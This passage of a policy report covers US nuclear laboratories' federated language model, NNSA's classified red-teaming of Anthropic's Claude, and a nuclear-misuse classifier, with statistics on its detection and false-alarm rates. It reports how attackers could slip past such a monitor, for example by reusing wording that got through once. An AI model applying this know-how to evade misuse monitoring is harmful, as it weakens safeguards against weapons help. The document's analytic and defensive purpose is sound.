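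### Chandler, the laboratories' joint language model

The three laboratories cannot easily share their text, so they built Chandler by federated learning, in which several sites train one model by exchanging weights but not data. Sandia led the project and NNSA's computing programme paid for it. Sandia says on its page *ASC Federated Models* that the larger aim is to shorten weapon modernisation cycles that now take more than a decade.

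Each laboratory starts with an identical copy of an open model. The project has mainly used Meta's Llama 3 family, in sizes of 1, 8 and 70 billion weights. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents with Torchtitan, an open-source library from Meta. At the end of each phase, Nvidia's open-source software NVFlare collects the three sets of weights, averages them and sends the result back for the next phase. Sandia Lab News calls each phase an epoch, though in machine learning the term usually means one full pass through the data. In the tests that Carlson describes, the sites exchanged weights every quarter of a pass, or eight times over two passes.

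The exchange needed a legal agreement as well as software, so computing executives at the three laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding on how to manage the data and transfer the weights. Such rules are necessary because some of the training text can be recovered from the weights. The project's stated research goals include preventing the model from memorising or reproducing the shared data.

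The size of the models was the main engineering difficulty at first. *NVIDIA FLARE* (2022) reports that Nvidia's developers were still working on support for very large messages. Carlson puts one copy of the 70-billion-weight model at about 130 gigabytes with 32-bit numbers, but that total fits 16-bit numbers better, since a 32-bit copy would take about 280 gigabytes. The server has to hold several copies at once, and the software at each site runs on login computers shared with other staff. Carlson reports that fixes the laboratories developed with Nvidia and others have removed the memory bottleneck.

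Torchtitan also had to run on different hardware, because Livermore's machines use AMD chips while Sandia's and Los Alamos's use Nvidia's. Sandia Lab News reports that it scaled well on both, including on Livermore's El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The published results for the 8-billion-weight model cover 1 to 32 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), and speed grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes. But 32 nodes is a tiny part of El Capitan, and the speed in words per second doesn't measure what the model has learned.

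Sandia's article does not say that anyone trained the prototype on classified data. Si Hammond's remark in the article that NNSA "is going to need" this ability suggests that it did not yet fully exist. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), which members of the project helped write, provides the clearest later evidence. It reports that after unclassified trials on public research papers, the team deployed the workflow on "larger classified machines including El Capitan" and then used it to train models on proprietary data from all three laboratories. An appendix adds that nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce the "classified portion" of the work. "Proprietary" could cover unclassified internal documents, but together these statements make it very likely that the laboratories have now trained a language model on classified text.

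### Averaging weights, and what uneven data does

The usual rule for combining the copies is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. If site *k* has *nₖ* documents, the sites have *n* documents in total, and a given weight ends the round at *wₖ* at site *k*, the new shared value is:

*w* = Σₖ (*nₖ*/*n*) *wₖ*

Suppose one weight ends a training round at 0.20 at a site with 600 documents, 0.50 at a site with 300, and 0.80 at a site with 100. A plain average would be 0.50. Federated averaging gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35, which is closer to the largest site's value. The server does the same for every weight, and all three sites start the next round from the averaged model.

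Neither average is clearly right for the weapons laboratories. Weighting by documents treats each document equally, so the largest site dominates and a small but important collection may have little effect. A plain average weights each site equally, but a document at the smallest site then counts six times as much as one at the largest. The number of documents is also a poor measure of their value, because ten thousand routine inspection forms may teach a model less than one good design history. Carlson confirms that the laboratories' real data is "not evenly balanced". Sandia Lab News says that the software averages the weights but doesn't give the formula.

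The sites' documents also differ in subject. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of weapons, while Sandia engineers most of the non-nuclear parts, so training on each laboratory's text changes the weights differently. Averaging three good models can produce a poor one, because a weight that helps in one network may depend on other weights that averaging also changes. Exchanging weights more often gives the copies less time to diverge, but the sites then spend more time sending files and waiting for each other.

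Experiments with public data suggest that this problem is manageable. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated*, trained models of up to 7 billion weights this way and found the method highly resilient to differences between sites. Kotevska and colleagues describe a harder test on four Department of Energy supercomputers, each with different chemistry tasks. Over eight rounds, the shared model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, fell from 1.39 to 0.37. If this is the usual kind of loss, the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from about 25% to 69%. The shared model also beat every model trained at only one site, but if the test covered all the tasks, those models were fairly easy to beat because each had seen only some of them. A comparison with a model trained on all the data in one place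 would show how much keeping the data separate reduces performance.

Carlson's team set up their trial on public papers partly to make that comparison. They split about 2 billion tokens evenly among the three laboratories and trained each model in three ways.

| Model size | All the data in one run | Sandia's third alone | Federated, three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
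| 8 billion weights | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion weights | 38 hours | 12 hours | not finished |

The largest model finished sooner than the middle one because it ran on 64 chips instead of 4. With three sites working at once, federated training should ideally take a third as long as a single run. The 8-billion-weight model took 28 hours instead of the ideal 15, so nearly half the time went on overheads, which can include waiting in the supercomputers' queues. Carlson reports that, with complex training methods, the server and the sites are active for only a very small share of the time but must stay in constant contact, which causes failures.

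Carlson's presentation gives these hours but no quality scores. The even split also made the trial easier than the laboratories' real data would be. The presentation reports that the models improved with reinforcement learning, in which another language model judges their answers and training rewards the better ones. This improvement is hard to assess without a figure, and a judge model that has had no access to the classified records may not detect wrong answers about them.

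### Policy, money and what the government has built

A budget law of July 2025 gave the Department of Energy $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, for data preparation and early work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*. Most of this money is probably not for training on nuclear secrets, though some commentary treats it that way. The law requires the department to provide the models to the scientific community through a shared cloud, and MeriTalk's *Reconciliation package pours billions into AI cyber programs* describes the purpose as new energy technologies. The American Institute of Physics lists a separate $115 million for NNSA to accelerate its missions with AI, which is a more likely source of funds for classified work. The term "self-improving" is vague and could describe a model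 that engineers retrain on every new batch of results, or one that proposes its own experiments and learns from them.

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, datasets and AI tools into one platform for training models and running AI agents. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) lists the deadlines, including 120 days for a plan to bring in datasets from other agencies, universities and companies, and 270 days (21 August 2026) for a first working demonstration. The platform must follow classification rules, so the order does not open the weapons archive to outside researchers or companies.

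A week later, NNSA (2025) asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and others for ideas. Its request for information covered developing and running AI on classified systems, preparing training data, building and improving models, and forms of partnership. The agency linked the request to faster nuclear weapons development as well as to non-proliferation, and it too wanted "self-improving" models, in this case for advanced physics and engineering. Replies were due by 23 January 2026. A request for information does not commit an agency to buying anything, but this one makes fairly clear that NNSA wanted outside help with training models on classified data as well as running finished ones.

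In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up, with Amazon Web Services, the first cloud authorised to process Secret Restricted Data across the agency's sites. NNSA plans to run its first Genesis work there. In July, NNSA (2026) presented plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build around Nvidia's chips. The same month, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that the two New Mexico laboratories would lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. None of these announcements names a company that will train a model on Restricted Data.

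The cloud could weaken the case for Chandler's method, because a shared, authorised environment removes one technical obstacle to pooling the laboratories' documents. Need-to-know rules would still apply, and each laboratory might want to keep control of its own records. NNSA's announcement mentions shared design tools, simulation and data analytics, but not language models.

Federated training is spreading anyway. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Siva Rajamanickam PhD* says Chandler's project leader now co-leads the infrastructure of the Genesis platform across all 17 of the department's laboratories. Carlson's team is also adapting the workflow to train large models of physical equations for Genesis. These models would be closer to surrogates than to chatbots, but each would learn from many kinds of simulation, possibly at several laboratories.

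### Does training beat giving a model the documents?

The case for training is fairly clear for surrogates. A trained network quickly works out the relation between 92,630 simulation runs, and researchers can measure its error. Pasting those runs into a chatbot's input and asking it to do the same would not be useful.

Nobody has published a study that puts the same questions to a language model trained on the laboratories' weapons archive and to one given the same documents through retrieval. Carlson's point about datasets that are hard to share is a reason to want a shared model, but it does not show which method gives better answers when an engineer is allowed to read the documents, as is usually the case within one laboratory.

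Evidence from related fields does not help much. *Inertial Confinement Fusion Forecasting via Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of general models on fusion data without further training. Claude 3 Opus's error score fell from 12.19 with one worked example in its input to 9.46 with three, so relevant material in the input can help a model without special training. However, predicting measurements from a few examples is quite different from searching decades of reports, and Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, is very old by the standards of late 2026.

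There are reasonable arguments for both training and retrieval. Training ought to help most when no search would bring the relevant documents together. Sandia's first set of about 150 million tokens is far too large to fit into a model's input, so retrieval has to select a small part of it, and it can pick the wrong part. Retrieval is better for ordinary factual questions, because an engineer can open the source and check it, and staff can add a new report to the index without retraining anything. It also delivers much of what people want from AI in the archives without training a model on the documents. *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, an account by Lee, a director at a contracting firm, describes the promise as finding decades of classified results with a question in plain language instead of a keyword search.

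The choice of base model makes it harder for training to outperform retrieval. The Llama 3 models that the laboratories used have no knowledge of anything after December 2023, and the team has since added only one other model, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Engineers could instead use the commercial reasoning model on Venado with a good search tool, and Llama might still be worse than that combination even if training improved it a great deal. On present evidence, retrieval looks like the better default for looking things up, while training on the archive is a reasonable experiment that has not yet proved useful.

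The laboratories could settle much of this themselves by testing the models. Experienced designers could write a few hundred questions whose answers they know and put them to the open and trained models, each with and without retrieval, and to the commercial model with retrieval. Other experts could grade the answers without knowing which system produced them. The questions would stay classified, but NNSA could probably publish the scores.

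## Using classified knowledge to test and filter public models

The government can also use its nuclear secrets to make a public chatbot safer without giving it any classified documents. NNSA has done this with Anthropic's Claude. Its specialists began testing the model in 2024, and in August 2025 the agency and the company announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign. The classifier scored very well on a few hundred invented prompts, but most of its alarms on real conversations could still be false. It has been unclear since early 2026 whether NNSA still tests Claude.

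### A secret that neither side can share

Suppose a chatbot gives a user a confident, detailed answer about weapon physics. The company's staff can compare it with textbooks, but if the answer goes further than the textbooks do, they cannot tell whether it is a real secret or a mistake. NNSA's specialists could tell, but they are not allowed to share their judgment with people without clearances, because confirming that the chatbot got a secret right would reveal the secret. Saying that the answer is wrong would also reveal some information, since it rules out one possibility.

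AI companies have a milder form of this problem in biology, where far more of the research is public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Opus 4.5, says restricted access to information is one reason the company has a limited understanding of who might misuse a model for advanced weapons work and which capabilities would help them.

Keeping secrets out of the training data does not fully solve the problem. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on Princeton University's CITP Blog, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. His case does not show whether today's models can work out real secrets from public physics.

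### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

The solution was to take the model to people with clearances. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that NNSA began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and here the testers tried to get Claude to help with a weapon. Amazon Web Services helped prepare the model for government use. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in a Top Secret environment. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

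The Opus 4.5 card dates the formal partnership from February 2024, but Anthropic's announcement about a later event with the national laboratories puts the start of the collaboration in April. The two sides most likely signed an agreement in February and began work in April.

The testers needed a classified environment because their questions alone could reveal which details matter. In a Top Secret environment, the government can keep the log of the tests, and testers can write the correct answer next to Claude's.

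Very little of this has become public. Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings. According to the Opus 4.5 card, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear risks itself, so it relied on NNSA's summary for that part of its safety assessment. Leaving the testing to NNSA is sensible, since it has the experts, but everyone else has to take the result on trust.

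### From a list of warning signs to a filter

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators for distinguishing possible weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it.

The indicators are not public, but the rubber seals from the earlier example show why such a list is hard to write. If the secret is that one particular additive keeps a seal soft for thirty years, an indicator that names the additive reveals the secret. An indicator that covers any detailed question about additives for long storage hides the additive among dozens of others, but it will also flag people who make tyres. A vaguer indicator is safer to share but flags more innocent conversations. NNSA presumably had to make this trade-off for much of its list.

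Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then built the classifier, which works a little like an email spam filter: it scores conversations so that the company can act on concerning ones. To test it, the team needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats and NNSA could not share classified material, so Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

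Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, whose staff checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. They exchanged only the indicators, invented prompts, scores and corrections, without sharing NNSA's secrets or users' conversations.

Corrections can still carry information. If two prompts differ in one detail and NNSA labels only one of them concerning, the company learns that the detail matters. A classification officer can check a few hundred prompts for such pairs, but checking a million would be much harder.

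The test may also miss gaps in NNSA's list of dangers, because the classifier and the prompts used to test it were both based on what the agency was willing to share. If NNSA left a danger off the list because naming it would reveal too much, the test might omit it too, and the score would not drop. The test therefore mainly measures how well the classifier applies the list, and only NNSA can judge whether the list is any good.

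Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. The published scores are probably too high if they came from prompts that the team had already used to improve the classifier, because it would have been adjusted to fit those prompts. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the test prompts were new.

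### What the test scores imply

In what Anthropic called preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning synthetic prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but the three percentages are enough to estimate it. Let *p* be the share of prompts that were concerning. The classifier got 94.8% of these right and all of the rest, so:

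0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

*p* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300 prompts, about 73%, or roughly 219, were concerning, and the classifier missed about 11 of them. Only about 81 prompts were benign.

Anthropic took the absence of false alarms on 81 benign conversations to suggest that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but 81 conversations are too few to support that claim. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of benign conversations, the chance that it makes no mistake on 81 of them is (1 − *f*)⁸¹. This chance is 44% for *f* = 1%, and still about 5%, the usual cut-off in statistics, for *f* = 3.7%. The result is therefore compatible with a true false-positive rate between zero and about 3.7%.

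The detection rate is based on more prompts, 219 concerning ones, and the same standard gives it a range of roughly 91% to 97%. Both ranges assume that real conversations resemble the invented ones, but Anthropic acknowledges that its test prompts were clear examples while real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

How much the missed conversations matter depends on what Anthropic does with the flagged ones. Suppose someone makes ten independent attempts, and the classifier has a 94.8% chance of catching each one. If a flag blocks the answer, the person has a 41% chance of getting at least one attempt through. If a flag only alerts an investigator, the person is almost certain to trigger an alert, because avoiding one would require the classifier to miss all ten attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, since a person whose wording got through once would keep using it. But the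 classifier should still work better for alerting investigators than for blocking answers, and Anthropic introduced it as part of its system for identifying misuse.

The classifier monitored only part of Claude's traffic when Anthropic introduced it. Anthropic did not say how much, but if the classifier checked a tenth of all conversations, it would catch at most about a tenth of the concerning ones.

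### Why most alarms are likely to be false

Nearly three in four test prompts were concerning, but real users hardly ever try to build nuclear weapons. This difference in base rates greatly affects how often an alarm is correct.

Assume that 1 conversation in 10,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. Both figures are illustrative, though the second is well within what the test allows. A million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is:

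95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

An investigator would have to open more than a hundred flagged conversations to find one that deserved attention, even though the classifier would be working properly. It would have the same detection rate as in the test and would still label about 99% of all conversations correctly. But benign conversations so outnumber concerning ones that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

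The table keeps 1 conversation in 10,000 concerning and changes only the false-positive rate.

| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

For about half of its flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 benign conversations. To show this by the standard used above, Anthropic would have to run about 30,000 benign conversations through it without a single false flag. A test this large is feasible with real traffic, since most of it is harmless and unrelated to nuclear physics, but NNSA's staff could not check that many labels by hand.

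Most conversations are about homework, code or recipes, and the classifier probably never flags these. Its overall false-positive rate could therefore be very low even if it often wrongly flagged nuclear conversations. A low overall rate would help the investigators, but the rate that matters to a nuclear engineering student is the one for nuclear conversations, which the overall rate would hide.

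The true base rate is unknown and may be much lower than 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The company included only notable or new cases, and it might withhold a nuclear case at the government's request. Still, the lack of nuclear cases is consistent with attempts being very rare. If only 1 conversation in a million were concerning, under 1% of flags would be correct even at the lowest false-positive rate in the table.

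### False alarms in real conversations

The classifier made mistakes when Anthropic used it on real traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations from people who were only discussing the news. An invented test set was unlikely to reveal this problem, because news changes what many people talk about at the same time. False alarms therefore cluster, and a classifier that works well in a quiet month may do badly during a crisis, when staff are most worried about missing something.

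Anthropic reduced the problem with what it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about enrichment may look suspicious on its own, but fifty similar questions on the day of a news report look like public interest. With this context, the second step correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

A second step can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example above, the classifier flagged 95 concerning conversations and about 10,000 benign ones. If the second step kept 90% of the concerning ones and only 1% of the others (both percentages are invented), investigators would be left with about 85 and 100, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. The improvement depends on the second step using information the classifier lacked, because a reviewer who relied on the same clues would repeat the same mistakes. Reviewing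 conversations together provides new information, but it could lead the system to dismiss a real attempt made during a week when thousands of people were asking similar questions.

Anthropic reports that the classifier also caught concerning content in live use. In its example, the classifier flagged deliberately harmful prompts from employees who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, since nobody had adjusted the classifier to those prompts. But a real proliferator would try to make their prompts look harmless, which the employees were not doing. Anthropic did not publish how many flags the classifier raised in live use or how many were correct, which would best show how useful it is.

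Anthropic's experience with biology shows how much innocent use a strict filter can catch. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky biology question, the system passes it to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August update that cut these switches by about 85% in testing, to let more everyday health and educational questions through. If most of the removed switches involved harmless questions, as the company implies, then most of the original ones did too. The nuclear classifier should affect fewer people, since many more users ask about their lab results than about reactors. A monitor that works in the background also disrupts an innocent user less than a switch to a weaker model.

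### Does a model without secrets need a filter?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the exercise proves little. In the institute's summary of the argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater".

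Anthropic says it built the classifier because developers need to watch whether models can give users dangerous technical knowledge as those models become more capable. By this reasoning, a company should have a working filter before its model becomes dangerous. That is reasonable, but it depends on later models being able to produce something that their training data did not contain.

Khlaaf is right about the limits of the evidence. If Claude was never able to help with a weapon, the classifier cannot have prevented one, and a high detection rate on invented prompts does not show whether Claude's answers would have been useful. NNSA's red-teaming addressed that question, but the results are secret, so readers cannot check whether the model had anything dangerous to reveal.

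The argument that a filter is "moot" because the training data contains no secrets is weaker. A filter can be useful even if the model was trained on no secrets, because it flags people as well as answers. The authorities would want to know about someone who spends weeks asking how to obtain nuclear material without attracting attention, even if the replies are poor. A model might also save a weapons programme time by collecting, translating and explaining public material, or by fixing errors in its calculations. None of this requires access to the archive, though such help would presumably benefit a government with trained physicists more than an amateur.

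NNSA could answer much of the objection by publishing a rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, includes scores from outside experts for biology and chemistry. The scale runs from 0 (no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts gave a median of 2. The card also reports how far the chemistry experts disagreed, with one giving a 0 and two others considering the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert.

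Publishing a single nuclear score for a whole model would reveal very little about any particular secret. The main drawback is that hostile governments could use a high score to choose which model to use. NNSA could reduce that risk by publishing the score only after the company had fixed the problem, or by saying only whether the model adds anything significant to public sources. Publishing only good results would not work, because readers could infer that a model with no published result had done badly.

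### Nuclear testing in 2026

Public information about these tests became scarcer in 2026. Opus 4.5's card, from November 2025, still had a short section on radiological and nuclear risk. Three months later, after the president's order against Anthropic, NNSA paused work that used the company's models. Testing Claude requires using it, so the pause probably stopped the red-teaming too. A federal judge has since found the order unlawful, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced resuming the tests.

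Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA's permission because the classifier runs on the company's own traffic, but it needs the agency's help to keep the classifier up to date. Without NNSA, the company can measure how often conversations match the old indicators, but it cannot tell whether those indicators still cover the right subjects as its models improve.

Anthropic has also narrowed its own rules. A 2025 version of its safety policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and the company had to strengthen its protections once a model reached one. By July, the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered only chemical and biological weapons. A separate threshold, for AI that greatly speeds up research in sensitive fields, mentions weapons development as an example, which could include nuclear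 weapons. But the policy says the company's evaluations under that threshold will focus on AI research for now.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 follows the new policy. The two are versions of one model, and Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards. The card covers chemical and biological risks at length but has no section on nuclear risk. The model may still have been tested for nuclear risk, since NNSA's results were always secret and the earlier card gave the subject only a paragraph. But the public can learn less about testing for nuclear risk from the newer card, even though the newer model is far more capable.

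It is reasonable to worry more about biology, because a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply, while the materials for biological weapons are easier to obtain. The need for nuclear material gives less protection against a state that already has it. The 2025 card had covered such cases by setting its higher weapons threshold at substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs".

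Much less is known about tests of other companies' models. Los Alamos helped OpenAI assess o1, and Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. Neither fact shows that NNSA has tested OpenAI's models as it tested Claude. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier model developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may well be easy to copy, but a company building its own version would still need indicators from NNSA and specialists to check the labels, and NNSA has a limited number of such specialists.

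### A classified test for hacking

The government's newest scheme for testing AI with classified knowledge concerns cyberattacks. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified assessment of how well AI models can carry them out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security agencies write a classified set of tests and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government networks, decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks the developers of these "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to an initial group of trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily.

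According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), the administration had settled the details of the tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, less than six months after the president had told agencies to stop using its products. The official who announced the tests did not explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results.

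The order does not create an equivalent test for nuclear knowledge. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was broader, calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The order's focus on hacking is understandable, since AI systems have already broken into real companies and there is no public case of one helping to build a nuclear weapon.

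Secrecy also does less harm to a test of hacking, because companies can measure a model's hacking ability themselves. Anthropic's September card reports results on four sets of hacking tasks, in which a program can often check whether an attack worked. If the NSA's classified verdict seemed wrong, Anthropic could dispute it with its own evidence. The company has no comparable evidence for nuclear weapons, where it could not legally write the answer key even if it hired people who knew the answers.

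In the Federation of American Scientists' analysis, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Liu proposes using independent research centres that work under government contract, already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The same objection applies to the nuclear classifier, since NNSA both chose the indicators and checked the labels.

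An independent check would be harder to arrange for nuclear weapons, because most Americans who know enough about weapon design work for NNSA's laboratories or used to. But Los Alamos and Livermore have been separate design laboratories for decades. One laboratory could write the questions and grade the model's answers, and the other could grade the same answers without seeing the first laboratory's grades. NNSA could then publish how often the two agreed, which would give outsiders some idea of how reliable the grading is without revealing the answers.

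## The argument that classified data is the one lasting data chokepoint

The weapons archive may also matter for limiting what AI can do in the wrong hands. One way to stop models from acquiring a dangerous ability is to withhold the data they would learn it from. Most training data is already public and can't be withheld, but the United States has kept its nuclear records secret for about eighty years. If models need those records to become good at weapon design, the archive is a data chokepoint, meaning training data that a dangerous capability depends on and that its few holders can withhold.

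The strongest version of this idea is that classified data held by states is the only data chokepoint that can last. It needs four premises:

1. A dangerous capability depends on the data, so a model trained without it is much less capable.
2. Outsiders cannot rebuild the data, or the knowledge in it, from other sources.
3. The holders can confine the data and any model they train on it.
4. No other body of data meets the first three conditions.

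Whether the data can be rebuilt and whether it can be confined are mostly technical questions. How much a weapon builder depends on the data varies greatly with who the builder is, and the claim that nuclear data is unique looks wrong.

### Who has argued for controlling data

Nobody appears to have published all four premises together. The closest published version is in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), which argues that if specialised data proves essential to a risky capability, controlling access to it might be a key step in reducing the risk. It suggests that a government or a private group could hold some sensitive data and admit only vetted researchers, which is roughly what the weapons laboratories already do. But it says data is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AI progress in general, partly because developers can increasingly train on synthetic data (computer-generated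 examples).

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) made an earlier, more general case for governing AI through its data. Scarce data gives its holders some control, but people can copy data, many can use it at once, and developers are getting better at synthesising it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats these same properties as a reason to control chips instead. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it and can expel a hacker who breaks in, but people who have downloaded a paper can easily keep sharing it after the original website removes it.

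This is a strong objection to controlling data that is already public. It is weaker for records that have never leaked, but it shows how fragile a data chokepoint is. A thief has to succeed only once, and the owner may not notice the theft, because the original is still there.

Other plans for restricting AI differ on whether to include data. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws on the control of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs, but it lists only chips, research ideas, model weights and the AI systems themselves as things to secure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes data, and cites the "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for restricting research ideas.

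The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts pathogen data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers measurements from altered viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones. Researchers would work with the most sensitive data in "trusted research environments", where they would bring their code to the data and take out only checked results. They could not export the raw weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Such an environment is very close to an enclave, except that scientists would need approval for their project instead of a security clearance.

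Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) presented the idea in the *Science* paper *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

The biologists can also point to published experiments on whether the data matters, which nobody can do for nuclear weapons. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of the researchers behind the five-level proposal later fine-tuned it on human-virus sequences, it became better at predicting sequences it had not seen. So the capability depended at least partly on the data, and people who had the data could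 restore it. Jassi Pannu, one of those researchers, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that if the data is still on the web, third parties can fine-tune a model on it, whatever the original developer left out.

Evidence from other fields is less specific. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing data seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes emerging evidence that models may robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering. Weapon design is such a field, so this evidence mildly supports the view that withholding the archive will work. But weapon design shares much of its physics and engineering with civilian subjects, which no developer would leave out of a general model.

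### Fissile material is the main barrier for newcomers

For a terrorist group, getting fissile material is a more obvious obstacle than lacking the classified archive. *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), part of a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, finds that the most significant barrier to building a crude nuclear device is getting enough fissile material, not expertise. In 1977, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment already thought that a small group could possibly design a crude device if someone supplied the material. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, agree that access to material is the main bottleneck, and think a group could possibly build a crude device using public information.

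A group with an excellent weapons model still cannot build a bomb without fissile material. Withholding the archive does some good if a group has stolen material but doesn't know how to use it. The National Academies expect a device built by such a group to be less reliable than a state's weapon, with a less predictable yield and a greater risk of going off by accident. Better knowledge might reduce those problems. However, this protection matters only after guards, fences and accounting for the material have all failed, and even a poor device could kill tens of thousands of people in a city.

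Experts expect AI to help such a group mostly with tasks other than weapon design. Case Lackner and Kara held two meetings with nuclear security specialists and AI developers in 2025. The participants worried most that a model could combine large amounts of public information, such as licence applications, environmental reports and court records, to work out which nuclear site was vulnerable. Some doubted how much the newest models would add, since older software can also search large collections. This public information is outside the archive, so keeping warhead records secret does not protect it.

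A state without nuclear weapons is in a similar position, but the case is less clear-cut. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors concentrate on the production of fissile material because it requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions. A state can do the final work on a weapon in small laboratories that are hard to find. For most such states, then, making the material is the slow step and the one most likely to expose them.

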